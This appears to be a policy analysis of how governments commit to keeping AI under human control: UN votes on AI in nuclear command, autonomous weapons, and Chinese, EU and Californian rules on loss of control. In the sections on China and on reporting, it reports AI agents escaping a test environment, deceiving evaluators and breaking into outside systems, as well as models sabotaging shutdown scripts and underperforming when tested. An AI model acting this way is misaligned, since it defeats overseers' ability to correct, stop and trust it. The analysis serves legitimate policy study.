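The three Western governments jointly explained their votes in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their 2022 commitment. The complaint is accurate but limited. The preamble mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as verifying that a state has destroyed its weapons, and leaves out better early warning.

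That is a weak reason to vote against a principle they accept, though. China, which gave similar reasons according to RSIS, only abstained. The three governments also had little to lose by supporting the text. The Assembly urged only states that had "not yet done so" to publish a policy, so the three could have claimed to have mostly met that request and put pressure on Russia.

The rest of their joint statement suggests the three governments had other concerns. They denied that the ban treaty could help create law binding on them. They also objected to another draft because it described nuclear guarantees to allies as "hastening nuclear decision-making". A vote for resolution 80/23 would have meant endorsing a text by supporters of the ban treaty that treats eliminating nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use.

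The Trump administration had a further reason to refuse. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare thinks the American vote on nuclear command follows from the same outlook. That may be right for the United States, but it cannot explain the votes of Britain and France, which did not oppose the broader resolution.

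Russia argued that the UN General Assembly should not discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. This is partly reasonable, because only those states know how their systems work, and a promise from one is worth more if its rivals make it too. But Russia is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so it can help prevent the discussion it wants to happen first. It could also have affirmed the principle without waiting for all five, as China and the United States did with each other. Russia's published doctrine already states that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons, though it does not mention AI.

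Pakistan raised the best objection. According to RSIS's summary, it argued that the sponsors overlooked dangers outside NC3 and the differences between nuclear-armed states. For example, if India used AI to track Pakistan's mobile missile launchers, Pakistani officers might feel pressure to fire early for fear of losing the launchers, even if people controlled every command system on both sides. This objection is a reason to add to the text, and it fits an abstention better than a vote against.

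India has told the UN that human judgment and oversight are essential in military AI, and ORF sees little sign that it will automate nuclear command soon. India therefore probably abstained more because it dislikes outside scrutiny than because of any plans for AI.

Nuclear-armed governments also have reasons they seldom give in public. One is secrecy, since a detailed account of who checks which signal could show an enemy where to interfere. The Assembly's exception for national security covers much of that information.

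Deterrence is harder to reconcile with openness than with human control. A government wants its enemies to believe that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s. By most accounts, it was designed to sense a nuclear attack and, if contact with the leadership was lost, let a small crew in a bunker order the launch. An enemy who is unsure how much of such a system is automatic may be more reluctant to strike first. So a government that keeps people in charge may still prefer not to explain how.

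### Austria and France

Austria, Ireland and Malta sponsored the resolution. France shares their EU commitments to dignity and human oversight, but it voted against the resolution, alongside Russia and North Korea. The obvious difference between France and the other three EU members is that France has nuclear weapons.

French officials might answer that their vote also reflects a political tradition. Since de Gaulle, French presidents have treated the nuclear decision as theirs alone and as the core of national independence, and the joint statement includes the phrase "sovereign decisions". But de Gaulle's doctrine developed alongside the weapons, so it is hard to separate the tradition's influence on the vote from France's interest as a nuclear power. The nine governments include democracies, a one-party state and a hereditary dictatorship, with different ideas about authority, but none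 of them wanted the General Assembly to set the terms of nuclear command.

Their interests also explain why the promises were so easy to make. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, so promising to leave the final decision to humans concedes almost nothing. It would be a bigger concession to let other governments ask how the rest of the system works. RSIS and ORF both interpret the votes roughly this way, as an attempt to avoid expectations that could later restrict the nuclear powers. Neither has inside evidence, but this interpretation explains the pattern better than the official reasons do.

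### The question returns in 2026

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the autumn of 2026. On December 3 it adopted Japan's annual nuclear disarmament resolution by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to Japan's foreign ministry. By the next day, no vote on a follow-up to resolution 80/23 had been widely reported.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the ban treaty's first review conference in New York, where on December 4 the treaty's 75 parties called on them to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. Almost 150 countries attended, including signatories and observers, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

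## Which governments plan for AI escaping human control?

China, the European Union and the state of California have all published texts that prepare for losing control of AI. The Chinese text is advice, while the European and Californian texts rest on binding law, which mostly requires companies to assess the danger and report what goes wrong. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises.

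By the autumn of 2026, officials had real cases to discuss. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have been sealed off. The agents broke out, deceived their evaluators, tried to hide their cheating and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had ordered any of these steps, according to CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), which summarizes a brief by a UN panel of scientists. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that in June another OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health insurance statistics without permission. OpenAI did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed a public address.

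### China's three frameworks

China's main texts on AI escaping human control come from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that also wrote the political test for chatbots. The committee published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024 and has revised it every September since.

In the 2024 edition, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a governing principle, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

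TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds examples of behavior already observed in AI models. Citing industry reports, the committee describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Some exploited faults in a test environment and broke into real outside systems to get a higher score. The committee names no company, but the last example closely matches the July escape.

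The shutdown example resembles a 2025 experiment by the American group Palisade Research. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. A likely explanation is that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, which would obstruct a shutdown as much as a wish to survive would. The committee reasonably concludes that such cases call into question both whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests work. Testers can learn little from a good result if the model behaves differently when it knows that someone is testing it.

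The committee is more tentative about self-improvement. It writes in the preface that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimize and improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That makes it somewhat stronger than ordinary advice, but it still belongs at step two of the commitment scale. Practice also lags behind the framework. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center of the cyberspace regulator, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing of models'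 safety guardrails.

The committee wrote the original scenario almost two years before the July escape, so scientists are its most likely source. At a British summit in November 2023, China, the United States and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The following March, Chinese computer scientists including Andrew Yao met foreign colleagues in Beijing and proposed red lines against AI that copies itself, seeks power or deceives its developers. Two of those three dangers appeared in the framework six months later.

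Party doctrine supplied some of the later wording. The third edition's principle on loss of control repeats, almost word for word, the means of control that Xi listed in Shanghai in July. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, starts from "bottom-line thinking", a Party phrase for preparing for the worst, and argues that designers should plan to avoid an AI "Chernobyl". This doctrine gives officials a reason to take a frightening scenario seriously, but it would not by itself lead anyone to worry about software that copies itself.

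The framework also reflects international rivalry. Among the safety risks, the committee lists unnamed countries' use of export controls and technological monopolies to cut off the supply of chips and software, though an American official would call those export controls a safety measure.

### Two governments reject a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in the development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. On Monday, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, Guo Jiakun, was asked about the essay and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). TC260 released its third framework the same day.

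So within hours, one part of the Chinese state warned that AI might escape human control and another dismissed Americans who were saying much the same. These positions conflict less than they seem to. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and had asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese diplomats were unlikely to welcome a safety warning that came with that claim and that request. The framework's first priority is to promote innovation, so its drafters want to make development safer without slowing it. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies.

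Trump's answer also reflected the rivalry between the United States and China. On the Sunday between the essay and Guo's reply, he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The order he signed in June and the accord of September 29 both let companies decide when to release a model. His adviser David Sacks went further and called the warnings doom-mongering.

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 he wrote that the company's strategy rested on "fear-mongering", the word the Chinese ministry used eleven months later. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that he repeated the charge of capture after Amodei proposed mandatory outside tests and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

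The charge has some merit. A company with billions in revenue can afford safety tests that might bankrupt a start-up, and chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But legislators can exempt small companies, and a waiting period would most affect the leading companies, which currently include Anthropic. A warning can also be true whatever the motive of the person giving it.

Zheng Youde (2026), in a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, handles this better than either government did. Zheng finds it odd that the laboratories warning about the risks kept building stronger models, and suspects that the warnings both reflect real risks and help the laboratories compete. Zheng also separates three things that the debate tends to mix up: the fact that agents broke out of a test, the estimate of how likely this is in ordinary use, and the political choice of whether to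 pause development. On that basis, Zheng rejects a general pause but criticizes American officials who treat every warning as hype.

### California's law

California has gone further than the federal government. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely. He then sought advice from a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Most of their recommendations went into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026.

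SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The plan must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

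SB 53 treats loss of control as a serious risk, but it dropped the duty in SB 1047 that addressed it most directly, the ability to switch a model off. A company that publishes a poor plan and follows it may still comply with SB 53. Industry interests probably explain part of the change, since most of the companies are in California and several lobbied hard against SB 1047. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it judged models by size and not by how people used them. New York passed a similar law to SB 53 in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027.

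Both states' reasoning is closer to consumer protection, on the view that the public should know what risks companies are taking. Neither state appealed to anything like human dignity. This reasoning fits the American tradition of preferring that companies disclose what they do rather than seek permission first. Trump's officials come from the same tradition but wanted neither requirement. SB 53 may not survive in its present form, because Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws threatens it too.

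### The European code of practice

European legislators copied the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control" almost unchanged into recital 110 of the AI Act, which also lists the danger of models that copy themselves or train other models. The binding duties are in Article 55, which requires companies that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to test the model, assess and reduce the risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 does not mention loss of control.

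A code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission, published in July 2025, fills that gap. It names loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-improvement and resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources. This definition is more exact than anything in Chinese. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing.

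A company that signs the code promises to set risk levels in advance, check its model against them before release, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. The company chooses the levels, which is a weakness, though the Commission's AI Office can see them and object. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. None of China's large developers was on the first list of signatories.

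A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet its duty under Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to the same maximum as for a breach of the Act's human oversight duties, and it can order a model off the European market. The code on its own is at step two, though the duty behind it is at step four.

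Europe's concern came mainly from experts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who later became co-chair of the UN panel, led the group that wrote the code's measures for reducing risk. Dignity plays little part in the reasoning, because an escaped model threatens the whole public rather than treating one particular person as an object. The duty did little harm to Europe's interests, since nearly all the companies that have to comply are American, but it did burden Mistral, the continent's main hope of a competitor. Europeans did not share Trump's or Beijing's impatience with the warnings of 2026. The 21 national leaders and the Commission called for mandatory testing in the same month as Amodei's essay.

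### Who would have to report an escape like July's?

If the July escape happened again and nobody was hurt, a signatory to the European code would have five days to report it. That deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model, including attacks that the model carries out. Lawyers disagree, however, about how far the Act reaches models that a company has never released.

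It is less certain whether the July agents' behavior counts as a "critical safety incident" in California. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents deceived their evaluators during a hacking test, which was not designed to provoke deception. A company could argue either way about whether the deception showed that higher risk, and the company makes the first judgment.

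| Text | Would an escape like July's have to be reported? | Deadline | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, backed by Article 55 | Yes, by signatories | 5 days | 2, with a step 4 duty behind it |
| California, SB 53 | Arguable if nobody is hurt | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 4 |
| New York | Arguable, on similar grounds | 72 hours | 4 from January 2027 |
| China, Framework 3.0 | No, it only advises | None | 2 |
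| US federal accord, September 2026 | No, it is voluntary | None | 1 |

China's general cybersecurity rules require the operator of a hacked network to report a major incident within hours, but the operator may not know what attacked it. Liu Dian of Fudan University told CCTV that Hugging Face had trouble working out who was behind the July intrusion.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in item seven. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold the next exchange in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not promise to slow development, to test models or to keep any system under human control. *Before the first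 AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both, with "Super Intelligence" in the White House text and "AI" in the Chinese government's. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list contains no sign of that agreement.

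Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

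A misunderstanding is a realistic danger. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company on its own, officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect that Washington had ordered it. The day before the third framework appeared, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A channel for explaining accidents would serve both governments even if neither cared about AI safety, so rivalry can encourage cooperation as well as prevent it. The July incident seems to have helped. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who attended discussions at the United Nations that week, said that calls for human control had become more specific because there were now real cases to investigate.

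The channel is still at step one. On November 17, the eve of the next meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union were more specific about a comparable fear, agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

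## Does ideology explain commitments better than power, interest or capacity do?

Ideology explains commitments fairly well in civil law but badly on weapons and nuclear command, where a government's military position explains them much better. State capacity mostly affects whether anyone enforces a rule. Changes of government explain a lot about commitments in the United States but little about those in most other countries.

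### The best case for each explanation

The evidence for ideology is most convincing where a government restricts itself. In 1978, French legislators barred both the state's own ministries and private firms from making judgments based solely on an automated profile. The rule did not benefit French industry or the French army. Its supporters defended it at the time on grounds of liberty, and governments of the left and the right have kept the principle since.

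Power and interest explain commitments on autonomous weapons better than ideology does. FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a Finnish briefing from May 2026, considered whether the great powers that lead in developing these weapons would thwart the majority of states, and two of them did so in November.

The list of countries that oppose the ban fits this explanation closely. In January, Fleck (2026) published a count by Stop Killer Robots' research team that listed 127 countries for a ban, 53 without a clear position and 12 against. Six of the 12 have nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea. The other six, Australia, Belarus, Estonia, Japan, Poland and South Korea, each have a nuclear-armed ally. None of the roughly 150 countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally was listed as opposed. Regime type predicts much less, since eight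 or nine of the 12 are electoral democracies, depending on how India is classified.

A campaign group sorted the countries, so some placements are arguable, but its count has been stable. In November it had 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Ondrej Rosendorf has studied what predicts support for a ban. In a passage quoted on Altmetric, a site that tracks discussion of research, Rosendorf expects that bringing in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States will be exceedingly difficult while campaigners insist on prohibition.

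Capacity explains why governments promise more than they enforce. Publishing a strategy costs less than employing inspectors. Strategies are now spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But in July the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 135 countries, found that enforcement and oversight were not keeping pace with new laws and strategies (summarized in Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*). Even the EU postponed its oversight duties because its regulators and standards weren't ready. Capacity can't explain Geneva or the nuclear vote, though, because the governments that refused were among those best able to keep such a promise.

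Legal tradition matters in a similar way, because lawmakers tend to adopt rules that their courts and officials already know how to apply. Russia's 2006 rule on automated decisions closely follows the EU's 1995 directive, and China's 2021 rule resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, though neither government shares the German theory of dignity. South Africa, which is in BRICS with both countries, also has EU-like rules in its AI policy framework, as GIGA notes.

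The case that elections explain changes in AI commitments rests mainly on the American reversal of January 2025, but other governments have changed policy without losing office. Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. In December 2025, still in power, it settled for a national AI plan instead, according to the University of Zurich's country reports on AI law.

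### France, Austria and Britain

France and Austria are both subject to the AI Act, the GDPR and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Austria sponsored the resolution on nuclear command and led the push for a weapons treaty, while France voted against the resolution and reportedly resisted the treaty. Their AI strategies would lead one to expect France to be stricter about weapons, since Antoine and Chalmers put the French strategy in their cluster that leans toward ethics and regulation, and the Austrian one in the growth-oriented cluster with the United States.

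Austria's anti-nuclear tradition, which France lacks, could support the ideological explanation. Austrians voted in 1978 against opening a nuclear power station they had already built, and in 1999 their parliament put a ban on nuclear weapons into the constitution. But this tradition also suits a small neutral country with no arsenal, so it doesn't show whether ideas or position explain Austria's stance. Interest explains Belgium's stance less easily. Belgium belongs to NATO and relies on American nuclear weapons, yet it campaigned beside Austria for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

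Comparing France with Britain raises a different problem for the interest explanation. Alexandra Ion, in a thesis at Central European University, treats them as similar economies that diverged on AI regulation. Both are also nuclear powers, and they voted the same way on nuclear command. But Britain has no general AI statute, and in 2025 its parliament relaxed the restriction on automated decisions that Britain had inherited from the GDPR.

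British ideas about the individual had not changed much by then, but Britain had left the EU. French leaders have also doubted strict rules. In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. France remains bound partly because it cannot repeal the AI Act alone.

### Geneva and Seoul

The United States and Russia refused the same commitment at Geneva but gave different reasons. American officials said that the law of war and elected leaders were enough, while Russian diplomats said that each state should choose its own methods of control. American opposition has lasted through governments with quite different views of international law, so military advantage is a simpler explanation for it than ideology. The two governments arguably now share the belief that no outsider may limit a sovereign state, but while this describes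 Trump's officials fairly well, it does not describe Biden's, who sponsored UN resolutions on AI and still opposed a binding weapons treaty.

Alliances may explain some of the smaller countries' choices. In December 2024, Argentina voted for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It had also told the UN that it supported negotiating a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). A year later Argentina, which has no nuclear weapons, joined the United States in voting against a resolution on human control of nuclear command. Javier Milei was president throughout, but Trump had taken office in between. Milei also admires Trump, so ideology may have played a part too.

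South Korea and the EU both require human oversight of software that screens loans. Comparing them is a weaker test of how different traditions affect policy than it first appears, because both protect human dignity, which has been in South Korea's constitution since 1962. The comparison is a better test of Huq's argument that the EU can be strict because it has few large technology firms to object. South Korea has several, including Naver, Samsung and LG, but still passed binding duties. Industry may have influenced the penalties, since South Korea's maximum fine is several hundred times smaller than the EU's.

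South Korea is also among the 12 opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons. Its long-held belief in dignity has led to human oversight of AI loan decisions, but the threat from North Korea has had more influence on its position on weapons.

### The United States from 2022 to 2026

Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI is the best single piece of evidence that a governing party's ideas matter. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, six months before he took office. The repeal cannot have been a response to DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington that winter, because R1 was released on the day Trump revoked the order. The official vocabulary also changed. In the American texts that Ramich and colleagues examined, "accountability" appears 7 times in 2022, 15 times in 2023 and never in 2025.

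The June 2026 order is evidence against ideology as the explanation, because the same president moved toward oversight after AI models had become much better at hacking. Military policy has hardly changed, and the Pentagon has so far kept its standard of appropriate human judgment under three presidents.

American policy changes so easily partly because nearly all the federal promises were at step three of the commitment scale or below, where a president can cancel them with a signature. South Korea's act was a statute, and it took effect on schedule even though the country had changed presidents in June 2025. So the effect of an election depends on how high on the scale earlier governments had placed their commitments.

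### Twenty predictions

The predictions for civil law and loss of control follow from Bradford's models and, for Russia, from its doctrine of sovereignty. Bradford's models do not cover weapons, so the predictions for weapons assume that each government applies its professed principles consistently. Europeans would then apply the principle of dignity to warfare, while the other three would accept no outside limits on the state.

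| Government | | Civil law | Weapons | Nuclear command | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Predicted | Personal rights against firms and the state | Binding limits | Support for the UN text | Binding duty on developers |
| | Happened | As predicted | As predicted: led the push for a treaty | As predicted: sponsored it | As predicted: AI Act, Article 55 |
| France | Predicted | Personal rights against firms and the state | Binding limits | Support for the UN text | Binding duty on developers |
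| | Happened | As predicted | Miss: reportedly resisted a treaty | Miss: voted against | As predicted: AI Act, Article 55 |
| United States | Predicted | Oversight left to firms | Own rules, no treaty | President decides, no outside terms | Voluntary promises |
| | Happened | Partly: some states passed duties | As predicted | As predicted: voted against | Partly: California passed a law |
| China | Predicted | Strict duties on firms, few on the state | Free hand for the state | State decides, no outside terms | Binding state control of developers |
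| | Happened | Partly: privacy law also binds agencies | As predicted: backs only a narrow ban | As predicted: abstained | Miss: advice only |
| Russia | Predicted | State control of models, few personal rights | Free hand for the state | State decides, no outside terms | Binding state control of developers |
| | Happened | Partly: 2006 law limits automated decisions | As predicted: blocked negotiations | As predicted: voted against | Miss: 2026 law covers ownership and values |

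Ideology gets 12 predictions right, four partly right and four wrong, but most of the 12 don't distinguish ideology from interest. On weapons and nuclear command, a person who knew only which governments had large arsenals would have predicted all ten results, including the two French ones that ideology gets wrong.

Interest explains civil law less well. China imposes strict duties on its own large AI companies, and interest does little to explain why French and Chinese law restrict public agencies. But interest explains China's approach to loss of control better than ideology does. One would expect a party that claims authority over everything to order its laboratories to prevent an AI from escaping, but a government trying to catch up with the United States has reason only to advise them.

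### What the statistics show

Only one statistical study, an undergraduate thesis, seems to have tested directly whether democracy predicts national AI policy. McIlvaney (2025), in *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy*, analyzed 2,010 policies that 69 countries reported to the OECD for 2016 to 2023. The thesis compared each country's yearly number of policies with an expert rating of how democratic its elections are, controlling for income, government effectiveness, digital capacity, year and country.

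McIlvaney found no significant effect of democracy. The p-values ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 for the four types of policy. For all policies together the p-value was 0.5, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would appear about half the time if democracy made no difference. For guidance and regulation, the type closest to human oversight, the model's expected count of policies fell from about 1.5 in the least democratic countries to 0.7 in the most democratic, with wide margins of error. McIlvaney fitted a curve, so the thesis gives no single effect size for democracy.

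Digital capacity did predict the number of policies. McIlvaney measured it with a UN e-government index that runs from 0 to 1, and the estimate implies that a country scoring 0.1 higher adopts nearly twice as many policies. The effect was not significant for guidance and regulation alone (p = 0.095). The thesis also gives identical estimates for the total and for one of the four policy types, so one of them may be a copying error.

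The bigger limitation is that McIlvaney counted policies without measuring what they require, so a binding Canadian directive on automated decisions falls in the same category as an American technical paper on explainable AI. The null result is decent evidence that democracies don't simply produce more AI policy, but almost no evidence about whether they accept stronger duties.

Other studies approach the question indirectly:

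- *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI becomes sentient. Its 24 democracies average 36.1 points and its seven other countries 22.4. A randomly chosen democracy would outscore a randomly chosen non-democracy about 93 percent of the time. But the gap is widest in research, adaptive capacity and public debate, which depend on wealth and free speech more than on regulation.
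- In *The Politics of AI* (2022), Fernando Filgueiras compared developing countries and found that authoritarian ones did better at producing AI development. The study didn't measure oversight.
- Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used surveys from 47 countries and found that democracy partly explains why people in emerging countries accept AI more readily. Warier voters could be one way that democracy leads to stricter rules, but nobody has traced that link.

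Some indexes cannot answer this question. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) averages a country's AI legislation with measures of democratic values and corruption into a single score, so any correlation between that score and regime type would partly reflect the democracy measures already in it. The Cambridge research project *The politics of AI governance*, at the Bennett School, examines the right question, why some governments turn broad ambitions into concrete commitments and others don't, but its description lists no findings yet.

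### What ideology does predict

Ideology predicts the content of a commitment better than its strength. A country's long tradition of individual rights does little to predict whether it will sign a weapons treaty, but it helps a good deal in predicting whose objection counts when software refuses someone a loan. In France, the applicant's own objection counts. It counts in China too, but the rules on algorithms also require platforms and officials to intervene for public order. Russian legislators spent 2026 deciding who may own AI models, and dropped a provision that would have let the applicant ask for a review.

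Traditions also influence which harms officials name. European legislators wrote about manipulation and social scoring, Chinese regulators about subversion and social disorder, Russian officials about foreign values, and Trump's officials about "ideological bias". *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) reports the same pattern across 74 national strategies. Of these, 68 endorse the ethical use of AI and 71 support research, but they differ much more on including and consulting citizens. Saying that citizens may take part therefore reveals somewhat more about a government's politics than endorsing "ethical AI", which reveals almost nothing.

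Ideology influences the choice of legal instrument less than it may seem. The EU writes product law because its treaties give it power over the market, and American presidents issue executive orders because Congress rarely passes AI statutes. But a constitution that divides power this way is a product of older political ideas. The influence of ideology is clearer where officials could choose their method. Chinese regulators could have tested chatbots only for accuracy, but they also tested for political content.

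### Too few cases, and a risk of circular reasoning

The table has 20 results, but far fewer are independent. Austria and France are both covered by the same AI Act, and Britain, France and the United States gave a joint explanation of their nuclear votes. With so few governments, several explanations can fit the same facts. A change within one country is better evidence than another comparison between countries, because the country's geography, constitution and army stay roughly constant. The American reversal of 2025 is informative for that reason.

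A second objection is that people infer a government's ideology from the same texts the ideology is supposed to explain. So only ideas older than AI policy count here. German dignity law, American due process and the Chinese phrase *yiren weiben* all qualify. Russia's traditional values are a less clear case, because Putin defined them in November 2022, three years after his first AI strategy.

Even old ideas are hard to use for prediction, because a political tradition contains several at once. Americans could justify both the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and its abandonment from their own political heritage, so knowing that heritage was not enough to predict either. Prediction became possible only once it was clear which party had won. "Ideology" therefore has to mean the ideas of the people in office, at least in countries where power changes hands.

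### Can words bind a government later?

Even a promise at step one can constrain a government. Once a government has justified itself by a principle, its opponents can quote the principle back, which makes it harder to abandon in public. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig (2001) called this rhetorical entrapment and used it to explain why EU members that expected to lose from admitting eastern Europe agreed to it anyway, after decades of presenting the Community as a home for all European democracies.

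The Soviet Union had a similar experience. In 1975 it signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included legally non-binding promises on human rights. Within a year dissidents in Moscow had founded a group to report violations, and Western governments raised such reports at later conferences. The dissidents could cite the Act in their arguments, but it did not protect them, and the police had broken up the group by 1982.

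Some promises about AI have already become more binding. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines became a source for the 2024 AI Act, and European legislators borrowed a phrase about loss of control from the Bletchley Declaration. In the United States, Biden's order and then a budget-office memorandum took up the Blueprint's call for human consideration, and Trump's officials kept part of it. In each case, people other than those who first made the promise had the power to turn it into a rule.

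Other promises did not become law. In 2021, Russian companies and officials promised that people could cancel significant decisions made by a machine. Drafters put a related right into the bill of March 2026, but the government removed it within months, and no independent court or opposition was strong enough to object. Australia has independent courts and a strong opposition, yet its government still dropped the mandatory guardrails. Strong institutions can help a promise survive but do not guarantee that it will.

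Quoting governments' own promises back to them has so far failed to win their support on nuclear command. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution that quoted the promise they made in 2022.
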